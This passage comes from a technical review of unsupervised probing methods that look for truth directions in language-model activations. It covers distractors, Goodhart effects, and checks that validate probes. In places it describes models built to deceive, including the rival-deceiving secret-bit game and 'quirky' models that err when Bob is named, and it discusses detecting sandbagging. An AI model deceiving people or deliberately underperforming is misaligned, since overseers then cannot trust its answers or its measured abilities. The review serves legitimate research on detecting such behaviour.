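| 10 | 15,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of an error above *x* is e^(−x) in the exponential case and x^(−2.5), for *x* of at least 1, in the power-law case. With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than one of 9 that a high score is nearly proof of a match. With exponential errors, each extra unit of error reduces the chance by the same factor, so a stricter threshold doesn't change the odds of a match. Under a power law, an error of 10 is almost as likely as one of 9, so the highest scores come mostly from large errors and the odds of a match fall back towards even.

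El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove corresponding results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises and then levels off if errors are exponential. If errors follow a power law, it rises, then falls back to its value without selection. The result depends on how thick the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1. For thick-tailed errors, they derive a rough limit on how strict selection should be. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%.

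These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, except for one worst case in which the expected goal falls without bound. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption for two families of distributions. When G and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b*, covariance *c*, and *a* greater than *b*, the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

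m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, this is 0.8*m*, as in the earlier example. The factor rises to 0.94 if the covariance is −0.2 and falls to 0.73 if it is +0.2. The correlation between M and G among the top candidates still shrinks to zero, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

In the 2025 paper's other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. Selecting for M then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster if the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. The paper also redefines strong and weak Goodhart by the expected goal instead of the correlation. Goodhart is now strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum and weak if it stays below its maximum. The power-law example with a goal between 0 and 1 is therefore strong by the 2024 definition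 and weak by the 2025 one.

### From tails to directions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's framework allows the candidates to be the weights of a neural network, so in principle it covers a set of probes trained from random starting points. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the framework to the parameters of whole AI systems. They argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default under continued optimisation, because the error can grow in any respect the objective does not constrain. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions and that nobody can tell in advance which case applies.

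The argument is harder to make for linear probes. A direction's match with a concept has a maximum, and so does its score if the probe has a fixed length, so neither has a tail that extends to infinity. The theorems, however, mostly describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict. Taking the best of ten CCS runs selects roughly the top 10%, which is stricter than the 14% limit for a correlation of 0.99. But that limit only applies if the errors have thick tails, and none of these works measured the errors of CCS probes.

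The error and the match are also unlikely to be independent here. A probe of fixed length that turns towards a distractor at right angles to truth must turn away from truth, so a larger error comes with a poorer match. The 2025 analysis is therefore the more relevant of the two, though neither of its cases describes directions well. Under the jointly normal model, the expected match is a fixed multiple of the score, so a proxy that is useful for ordinary candidates stays useful for the best-scoring ones. In the example with Alice, the relationship reverses because a single salient feature has the best score. One such outlier can cause the same failure as a thick tail, even when there is no tail to estimate.

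With labelled data, a researcher can check whether this happens by plotting the match against the score for a few hundred directions. But nobody can measure G on the questions for which people want a label-free search, so the researcher has to assume that the same pattern holds there.

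## What steers the search towards the intended concept?

A researcher who suspects a distractor can try to remove it from the activations, look beyond the first direction the search returns, add requirements to the criterion, or use labels from easier questions. Each remedy has helped on some data but depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Removing the distractor from the activations

Cluster normalisation, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* introduced, centres the activations within groups of similar questions instead of over the whole data set:

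1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages. The paper uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, and requires at least five pairs in each.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result as usual.

The earlier formula for Alice's opinion shows why this can work. With *a* for the attached answer, *o* for her opinion and *c* for the correct answer, each +1 or −1, the activation was

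φ = *a*A + *o*O + *c*C + *ao*M + *ac*T

The terms that contain *a* have opposite signs in the two texts, so they cancel in the pair's average and leave *o*O + *c*C. If O is long, the clusters separate the questions by Alice's opinion. In the cluster where *o* is +1, the difference between the two texts is 2A + 2M + 2*c*T. The first two terms are the same for every pair in the cluster, so centring removes them and leaves only the truth term, 2*c*T.

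On Mistral-7B, with the film reviews and planted distractors described earlier, average accuracy on sentiment changed as follows:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

With random words, cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap to the labelled probe, which scored 94%. It also usually helped on the other five models. It helped less with Alice's opinion, where PCA hardly improved for Mistral-7B and the probes on Phi-2 got worse. On a set of common claims with no planted distractor, it changed accuracy by at most one point.

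The method assumes that a pair's average contains no information about the correct answer. This is doubtful for film reviews, because both texts contain the same review and the term *c*C remains in the average. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, *c* would be constant within each cluster, and centring would remove truth along with the distractor. Small clusters carry a similar risk, because all their questions can have the same answer by chance. If "Yes" and "No" are equally likely to be right, this happens with probability 1/16 in a cluster of five.

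Another weakness is that the clusters depend on the length of O, while the harm comes from M. Clustering will therefore miss a distractor that is prominent in the differences between paired texts but not in their averages. This may be why the method gave no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems with a professor's opinion. The averages there also reflect everything else that varies between maths problems. They did not examine the clusters, so this explanation is untested.

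Labels for several concepts offer another way to remove a distractor. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use them to find directions for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. (They call their method CCS too, but it is unrelated to contrast-consistent search.) They start with the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all the concepts. Then they compute

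A = S_target − *r* × (average S of the other concepts)

where S is a matrix that records how widely a concept's activations spread in each direction, and *r* sets the strength of the correction. They keep only the part of the difference that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A, the directions in which the target's activations spread widely and the others' do not.

In a test with ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The uncorrected direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. With the correction, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. The method needs labels for the target concept but not for the topic. It can remove a distractor only if the distractor also varies in the texts about other concepts.

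### Looking past the first direction

Schouten and Bloem rank many directions instead of removing anything. Let S now be the matrix whose rows are the sums of the two centred activations in each pair, and H the matrix that contains all the centred activations. Their main method solves

(SᵀS − HᵀH) *n* = λ*n*

The solutions are eigenvectors, directions *n* that the matrix on the left only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. If X and Y are the projections of a pair's two texts onto *n*, then

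λ = Σ [(X + Y)² − (X² + Y²)] = 2 Σ XY

So λ is strongly negative if the two texts tend to have large, opposite projections, near zero if their projections are unrelated, and positive if they tend to match. The direction with the most negative λ ranks first.

The eigenproblem leaves out the X² and Y² terms that make PCA favour a wide spread of any kind. A pair with projections of 1 and −1 contributes −2 to λ. If each projection is independently 3 or −3, the average contribution is zero, so the eigenproblem selects the weak but consistent direction instead. With real activations read at the full stop, it was 93 to 99% accurate on the three data sets where PCA did little better than guessing. Unlike CCS, it also has no random starting point. On SNLI, read at the answer token, it scored 82%, while the thirty CCS runs ranged from 49 to 90%.

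Salience still affects the order in which the method returns directions. Projections of 3 and −3 contribute −18, so a perfectly consistent distractor comes before an equally consistent truth direction with smaller projections. A second version of the method uses the ratio described earlier, which gives the two directions the same score. Neither version identifies which direction is truth, but both return the other directions as well as the first.

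This helps because truth may be the next most prominent feature after the distractor. In the earlier example with activations (*t*, 2*s*) and −(*t*, 2*s*), where *t* is truth and *s* is agreement with Alice, a correlation of 0.6 makes the first direction 80% accurate on truth. The second direction is about (0.94, −0.33), which gives 0.94*t* − 0.66*s*. The *t* term always has the larger magnitude, so this direction is always right about truth. In this noise-free example, this holds for any correlation below 1.

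The eigenvalues can also reveal that a data set contains more than one contrastive feature. If a single eigenvalue stands out, as it did on Amazon reviews, the pairs probably isolate one feature. Two stood out on the unmodified COPA questions about causes and effects. The texts with the most extreme projections onto the top direction show how Schouten and Bloem recognised that it tracked pleasant and unpleasant options:

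| Situation | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist conducted an experiment | She fabricated her data (3.9) | She validated her theory (−2.9) |
| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.1) | I lit a candle (−2.2) |
| I finished a page of the book | I ripped out the next page (3.1) | I turned to the next page (−3.5) |

Burning dinner is the more likely cause of the alarm, but fabricating data and ripping out a page are the less likely effects. So the unpleasant option scores high whether or not it is correct. The scores also fit this pattern in an example where neither option is especially pleasant or unpleasant. For "I pushed the gas pedal", the options were that the car accelerated and that its door opened. Both texts scored close to zero, although the first option is clearly right.

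The second direction was 70% accurate on truth, which shows that the model did represent something close to the intended concept, but Schouten and Bloem needed labels to measure that accuracy. Reading extreme examples showed that the top direction was wrong. It would have been harder to confirm the second direction this way, because a direction that is right only 70% of the time has many exceptions.

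A researcher who knows about a second feature can deliberately add it to the data. Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements for each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation, and searched for directions along which the four cancel when added up. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true without its negation, and the third tracked whether a negation was present. Because each city appeared in every combination, the search could separate features that a single contrast pair would have mixed.

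### Adding requirements to the criterion

CCS requires a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Other requirements could exclude some of the features that pass this test. One candidate is paraphrase invariance, since rewording a statement should not change whether it is true.

The research group EleutherAI built this into a method called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The researcher writes several paraphrases of each statement and averages their activations. For each direction, let X and Y be the projections of these averages for the two members of a pair, V the average variance among paraphrases of the same text, and G a measure of the gap between labelled true and false examples. The method then finds the direction that maximises

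α [Var(X) + Var(Y)] − 2γ Cov(X, Y) − βV + σG

The four weights control confidence, consistency, paraphrase invariance and supervision. When α equals γ and the other two weights are zero, the formula reduces to PCA on contrast differences. When only σ is above zero, it gives the difference between the averages of true and false examples. The answer is always the leading eigenvector of one matrix, so the search needs no random starting point, though the eigenvector's sign remains undetermined.

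The invariance term excludes features that change with the wording, such as a text's length or its final punctuation. It does not exclude Alice's opinion if every paraphrase repeats it. To exclude her opinion, the researcher can include each question twice, once with each opinion, and treat the two versions as paraphrases. In the example with *t* and 2*s*, the average of the two versions is then (*t*, 0), so the distractor has no salience. The variance among paraphrases is 4 along the Alice direction and 0 along the truth direction, so the invariance term penalizes only the distractor. This method needs no labels, but the researcher has to know what to vary.

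EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It trained the probes on easy questions in prompts where the model answered correctly, then tested them on harder questions with "Bob" in the prompt. The best settings in a sweep had an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference in averages and 0.611 for PCA. These gains are small, and EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. Paraphrase invariance was at most slightly useful. The best settings gave weight to variance but none to negation consistency, the property CCS is based on.

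This result warrants caution partly because the probes read the activations at the answer, whereas the fine-tuning had prepared the models for prompts that stop before it. The test also measures transfer to a context where the model makes mistakes, so it doesn't show how well paraphrase invariance would exclude a distractor that depends on wording.

Hänni, writing for a team that included another of the later developers of cluster normalisation, proposed a more general approach soon after CCS appeared. The idea is to search for a concept by its "shape", meaning the relations it has to satisfy:

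1. Choose one or more concepts, such as truth or preference.
2. Write down relations that they satisfy.
3. Turn each relation into a loss that is zero when the relation holds.
4. Search the activations for features with the lowest total loss.

For truth, a relation could come from an inference rule. If A is true and A implies B, then B is true, so at least one of "A", "A implies B" and "not B" must be false. The product of their three probabilities should therefore be zero, and this product can serve as a loss. For preferences, the relations could be the axioms of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In a network trained to predict a physical system, a search for conserved quantities such as energy could look for features that stay constant over time but differ between starting states.

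Ranking is another case. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS from yes–no answers to ordered lists by requiring comparisons between items to be consistent. The resulting probes ranked items at least as well as prompting did.

Each requirement excludes some distractors and leaves others:

| Requirement | Excludes, for example | Leaves, for example |
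|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases get the same score | Length, punctuation | An opinion repeated in every paraphrase |
| "A and B" is true only if both parts are | Random labels on compound statements | Any consistent set of beliefs |
| Items form a single ranking | Features with only two values | Area, when the target is population |
| Preferences follow the axioms | Preferences that go round in circles | The expected value of any quantity |
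| The value stays constant over time | Position | A weighted sum of two conserved quantities |

Hänni acknowledged this weakness, noting that the axioms for preferences hold for the expected value of any random quantity. Logical constraints have the same limitation. Of the eight ways to label A, B and "A and B" as true or false, four are consistent, and those four include every combination of labels for A and B. Adding compound statements therefore restricts the labels on the compounds and can settle which end of the direction means "true", but it does not restrict the labels of unrelated basic statements.

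More complicated relations are also harder for the model to represent. If it does not represent whether "A implies B" is true, the loss penalises the truth direction for that failure. The post described possible experiments but reported no results for the new relations. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses a relation of this kind to measure whether a finished CCS probe stays consistent when statements are rephrased with the opposite polarity, rather than to make the probe more accurate.

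### Adding labels from easier questions

Labels on easy questions tie the search to the intended concept without requiring anyone to answer the hard ones. Besides the easy-to-hard probe, which learns only from labelled comparisons of two numbers, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a mixed loss:

CCS loss on the hard questions + *w* × labelled loss on the easy questions

The hope was that the unlabelled part would find features that matter for the hard task and the labelled part would reject those unrelated to truth. But the labels can reject a distractor only if it varies in the easy data. Suppose the hard activations are again (*t*, 2*s*), while the easy texts don't mention Alice and have activations (*t*, 0). A probe with weights (5, 20) answers every easy question correctly with more than 99% confidence. On the hard questions its sum is 5*t* + 40*s*, so its answers always follow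 Alice and are both confident and consistent. Both losses are below 0.01. The labels may still steer training towards truth by strengthening its weight early on, but the mixed loss does not rule out the distractor.

In Canavan and colleagues' tests with natural distractors, neither probe overcame the political leaning of the statements or the toxicity of the comments. The easy labels were for comparisons of numbers, which contain neither politics nor insults, so they carried no information about those features. Adding more easy data sets made little difference in preliminary tests on the maths problems.

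The difficulty gap is a separate problem. Mallen and Belrose (2023), who created the models that make errors for Bob, found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* that simple probes could recover correct answers to problems harder than those the probes were trained on. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, trained and tested language models on six benchmarks, each divided into ten levels of difficulty, and found that performance fell significantly as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened, whether the test questions were harder or easier. That study trained whole models rather than probes, but its result is a reason to choose labelled questions as close in difficulty to the target questions as people can reliably answer.

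The labelled examples should also include cases in which truth and the distractor disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so labels from those conversations cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of *q* for the truth has an AUROC of exactly 1 − *q* for the required answer.

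On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe trained to read the true value of a bit only from conversations with allies ranked almost everything backwards when tested on rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006. After Jayabahu added labelled conversations with rivals to the training data, the AUROC was 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including conversations where the truth and the model's answer differ. This was also an easy case, because the prompt stated the bit outright. Probes on two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 even with labels only from allies. So when the labels fit both the truth and the model's answer, what the probe finds depends on something else about the model.

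The amount of disagreement needed depends on the method. In the example with *t* and 2*s*, the difference between the averages of true and false examples follows truth only if the correlation between the two features is below 0.25, so Alice must be right in fewer than 62.5% of the labelled cases. A researcher with more labels than that method needs can discard cases in which Alice is right until she is right in half of those that remain.

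### Combining many probes

Even if the most prominent feature is not the intended concept, another probe may have found that concept. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, using either random directions or the leading principal components of the contrast differences. They tried two ways of setting the weights.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and gives each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling out. However, it also aligns every probe with whatever the ensemble already tracks, and a feature that many probes share is likely to be prominent.

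The other scheme weights each probe by its success on the easy labelled questions, in proportion to

e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. But if 127 other probes perform at chance, it has only 30% of the total weight. Principal components also differ greatly in variance, so the leading ones can dominate the combined score even with modest weights. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling all the scores to equal variance, and the ensembles did worse on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion. Many of the lower-variance components are probably mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies.

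Ensembles of principal components succeeded on the political statements but not on the comments from news sites. On the mixture of maths and political opinions, the ensemble weighted by easy questions ranked the maths solutions poorly. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles help only occasionally. They don't explain why the political statements were the exception, so it is hard to predict where else an ensemble would work.

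### Choosing a remedy

If the researcher knows what the distractor is, the most direct remedy is to change the data, which requires no labels for the target concept. The researcher can remove Alice's opinion from the prompt, or include each question with both opinions so that they cancel out. The experiment with cities and negations shows that such a design can work in a real model. If the texts can't be changed, cluster normalisation is an alternative, provided that the distractor divides them into clear groups and the correct answer does not. A gradual feature such as length may not form clusters.

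To check for distractors that nobody has identified, it is sensible to start with the eigenvalues, which take little compute to calculate. Several large eigenvalues are a warning sign, but a single large one does not prove success, because the pairs may isolate the wrong feature. Labels on the target questions can help to choose among several candidate directions, but a handful of labels is not enough. Suppose ten candidate directions are all useless and independent, and the researcher may choose the sign of each. With ten labels, there is a 99% chance that at least one direction will look at least 70% accurate. With a hundred labels, the chance is below 0.1%.

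When only easy questions have labels, training the probe on them alone has an advantage over the mixed loss because imbalance or a distractor in the unlabelled data can't affect the training. This probably explains the probe's success with malicious commands on the larger model. The probe can still pick up distractors from the easy questions, so these should include some on which a suspected distractor gives the wrong answer.

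None of these remedies has proved reliable when the researcher has no labels and doesn't know what the distractor might be. The researcher can still keep several candidate probes instead of one and look for questions on which they disagree. If truth and Alice's opinion coincide on 80% of questions, only about one in five randomly chosen questions will help distinguish them, so an expert's time is better used on the questions where the probes disagree.

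## How can one check that the concept found is the intended one?

A search returns a direction that sorts questions into two groups, but the direction itself doesn't identify the concept that separates them. Checks range from a few seconds of computation to training a new model. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first because they can expose a failed search early, although a prominent distractor will pass most of them.

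### Floors, ceilings and arbitrary labels

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that untrained random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy data sets, so a trained probe that scores 75% on them does no better than a random one, even though guessing would give 50%. A random direction is as likely to be right 25% of the time as 75%, so the random probes' high average depends on using labels to choose each direction's sign.

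The floor rises with the concept's salience. Suppose the concept has two equally common values and accounts for a share *s* of the variance in the contrast differences, and the rest is normally distributed noise spread over many directions. After the choice of sign, the average accuracy of random probes is then about

½ + arcsin(√s)/π

| Share of variance from the concept | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
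|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of random probes | 53% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

In this model, a random baseline of 75% means that truth accounts for half of the variance, so even a crude search should find it. One CCS developer also saw the result as evidence that accurate directions can be salient, but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and data sets. The developer added that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

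The accuracy of a probe trained with labels serves as a ceiling for the unsupervised probe. If the labeled probe does little better than random probes, the activations may not contain the concept in a form that a linear probe can read. The researcher has to measure the ceiling on new questions, because a probe can fit its training examples whatever their labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its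 accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on grammar, but much more of the hidden-layer probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

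*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

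For concept searches, a bigger limitation is that random labels don't resemble a distractor, so a probe that finds a distractor correlated with the target can still have high selectivity. Suppose a probe follows Alice's opinion, and Alice is right 80% of the time. It scores 80% on truth and about 50% on random labels for new questions, so its selectivity is about 30 points even though it doesn't detect truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when such a distractor exists.

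A control built around a known distractor is more informative. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but the control doesn't test for other distractors.

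### Does the result survive a rerun?

Repeating the search with other seeds, layers, prompts and data sets shows how much the result depends on arbitrary choices. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from thirty starting points on each data set. On ent_bank, accuracy at the full stop averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so a single run could have looked excellent or poor.

On COPA, accuracy at the full stop averaged 48%, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Thirty unrelated, useless probes would also score near 50%, so the small spread is not evidence of stability. Comparing the answers that different runs give to the same questions is a better check.

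Comparing directions can also make probes that give the same answers look different. In an example from the discussion of *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, all true texts are at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), so each coordinate alone separates them perfectly. The coordinate directions are at right angles, but probes along them give identical answers.

Another useful test is to make small changes to the text. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a labelled probe kept its accuracy, so the activations still contained the information that CCS no longer found. CCS did better with such endings when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

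Farquhar and colleagues tested three plausible prompts for TruthfulQA: a plain one, one with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and one that presented those instructions as given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the searches did better with the instructions, especially PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such details shouldn't matter to a method that detects truth. But the instructions may also have changed what the model computed, since true and false answers formed no visible clusters with the plain prompt. Training a labelled probe for each prompt can help show whether the instructions changed what the model computed or only what the searches found.

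Getting the same result across runs cannot rule out a prominent distractor, since the CCS runs on Chinchilla consistently followed Alice's stated opinion. Agreement between CCS and PCA is also weak evidence that the concept is the intended one, because both methods tend to find directions with high variance.

Success on several data sets, which CCS has shown, is better evidence than success on one, because a distractor would have to be present in all of them to explain it. But data sets can share a distractor, such as the likelihood of the text.

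### Testing rival explanations

The next step is to list the distractors that could explain the result and test each one. A probe that is 80% accurate on truth might detect truth with random errors on 20% of questions, or it might perfectly detect a distractor that has a correlation of 0.6 with truth, as in the earlier example with Alice.

Labels for the distractor can already separate these cases. The distractor probe matches the distractor label on every question, while the truth probe matches it on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Distractor labels are often easier to get than truth labels, since anyone can record a text's length or the opinion stated in a prompt.

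A stronger test changes ρ, the correlation between the distractor and truth:

| What the probe reads | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the distractor | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Truth, with random errors on 20% of questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Truth on a random half of questions, the distractor on the rest | 90% | 75% | 60% |

The mixed probe in the last row is easy to miss because it has the highest score on the original data and never falls below 50%. Only the decline in its score shows that it partly follows the distractor.

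The researcher has to choose the probe's sign on the original data and keep it for the reversed data. Choosing it again on the reversed data would turn 20% accuracy into 80%, and a probe that reads only the distractor would pass.

Which data to use depends on the suspected distractor:

| Possible distractor | Data that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | Negated statements, where the likelier text is often false |
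| An opinion in the prompt | The same questions with randomly chosen opinions |
| Whether an outcome is pleasant | Questions whose correct answer is unpleasant |
| Length or punctuation | True and false texts with the same format |
| The model's own answer | Prompts that lead the model to answer wrongly |

A commenter on the post *how well do truth probes generalise* recommends using negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", to test whether a probe tracks truth or only likelihood. The likelihood LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements had a correlation with truth of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked only likelihood should therefore do much worse than chance on these statements, but labelled truth probes often still did well.

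A probe that fails on negated statements may have been detecting a statement's likelihood, or whether the statement would be true without its negation. If the probe succeeds on them, neither feature can explain its performance.

### Changing the activation

A probe may find a direction that tracks the right concept but that the model doesn't use. To test this, a researcher can steer the model along the direction and see whether its behaviour changes in the way expected for that concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that shifting a small group of hidden states along a truth direction made the models tested treat false statements as true, and that shifting them the other way had the opposite effect.

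Steering a model strongly in any direction disturbs it, so the comparison should include a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at strengths that changed a model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In one test, they steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions the models had answered wrongly and with little consistency, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction.

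Steering also corrected 3 to 11% of the errors on questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. Steering along a random direction corrected 6 to 9%, so these corrections don't show that steering retrieved facts. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so the figures are rough.

An intervention can also fail because the direction that reads a concept best is not always the best one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker studied this with a family of directions

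w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction is adjusted to avoid variation that would make the classes harder to tell apart. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ.

The earlier example of an activation (*c* + *o*, *o*), where *c* is the concept and *o* is another feature, shows the trade-off. If *c* and *o* are independent and each is +1 as often as −1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1), and the probe's output is (1 + λ)*c* + λ*o*.

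| λ | Direction | Output of the probe | Change in *o* when a push raises *c* by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | *c* | −0.50 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2*c* + *o* | −0.33 |
| 10 | (11, −1) | 11*c* + 10*o* | −0.08 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | *c* + *o* | 0 |

The last direction changes only *c*, but it is a poor classifier because *o* affects its output as much as *c* does.

Real models showed the same pattern for truthfulness. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but when side effects were held equal, steering with them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, so the gap depends on the concept. Across both concepts, Δμ had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe.

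If pushing along a probe's direction has little effect, the researcher can use the probe only to sort the texts into two groups, then push along the difference between the two groups' average activations. One of the developers of CCS suggested calculating this difference to get a better direction.

A related test is to remove a direction from the activations and measure how much accuracy falls. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that removing the difference between the average activations for true and false texts lowered the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%, while removing the direction CCS found had little effect. Some readers replied that this may be a general fact about linear classifiers rather than about language models.

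A successful intervention can also mislead. If a model relies on Alice's opinion, pushing along the direction for agreement with her will change its answers too. The researcher needs to test the push on inputs where truth and Alice's opinion predict different results, such as texts that don't mention her. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spurious biases contribute substantially to the success of steering on individual inputs, and that steering towards some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

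### Models with known answers

Testing whether a probe follows the truth or the model's own answer requires a model that answers wrongly even though it represents the right answer. Mallen and Belrose created "quirky" models for this purpose, which make errors when the prompt names Bob but not when it names Alice. Their collection includes 12 data sets and 96 models.

They trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The result is the share of the gap between the two contexts that the probe recovers:

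(probe's AUROC with Bob − model's AUROC with Bob) / (model's AUROC with Alice − model's AUROC with Bob)

For example, if the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.15 with Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would reach 0.86 with Bob. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% on average, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. Unsupervised probes fitted on all the data recovered only 15% and 36%. Probes worked best in the middle layers, while late layers tended to reflect the model's output.

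This test can show that a probe doesn't just read the answer the model is about to give, but it can't exclude a distractor that has the same relation to truth in both contexts, such as the likelihood of the statement. The quirk is also artificial, and brief fine-tuning may leave the original representation of truth intact. A model that learned to give wrong answers during ordinary training might represent truth differently.

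Researchers still use quirky models. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, tests a method based on sparse autoencoders partly on 1,200 factual questions with quirky models. The secret-bit game described earlier, in which models report truthfully to allies and deceive rivals, serves a similar purpose and has the advantage that the researcher knows the bit in every conversation.

Other test models hide a specific piece of information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Methods that used the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs, so success on this model doesn't show that a method can find information available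 only in the activations. The task is also to recover a word, rather than to distinguish truth from a competing feature.

### Labels can fit the wrong feature

If a distractor matches the labels perfectly, a probe trained on those labels may find the distractor instead of the intended concept, just as an unsupervised search may. This can easily happen when natural examples are scarce. Suppose researchers want to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but have never caught a model doing it unprompted. They might generate examples with special instructions and take the normal examples from ordinary use. A probe could then separate the classes by detecting which texts were generated for the experiment, and miss a model that sandbags unprompted.

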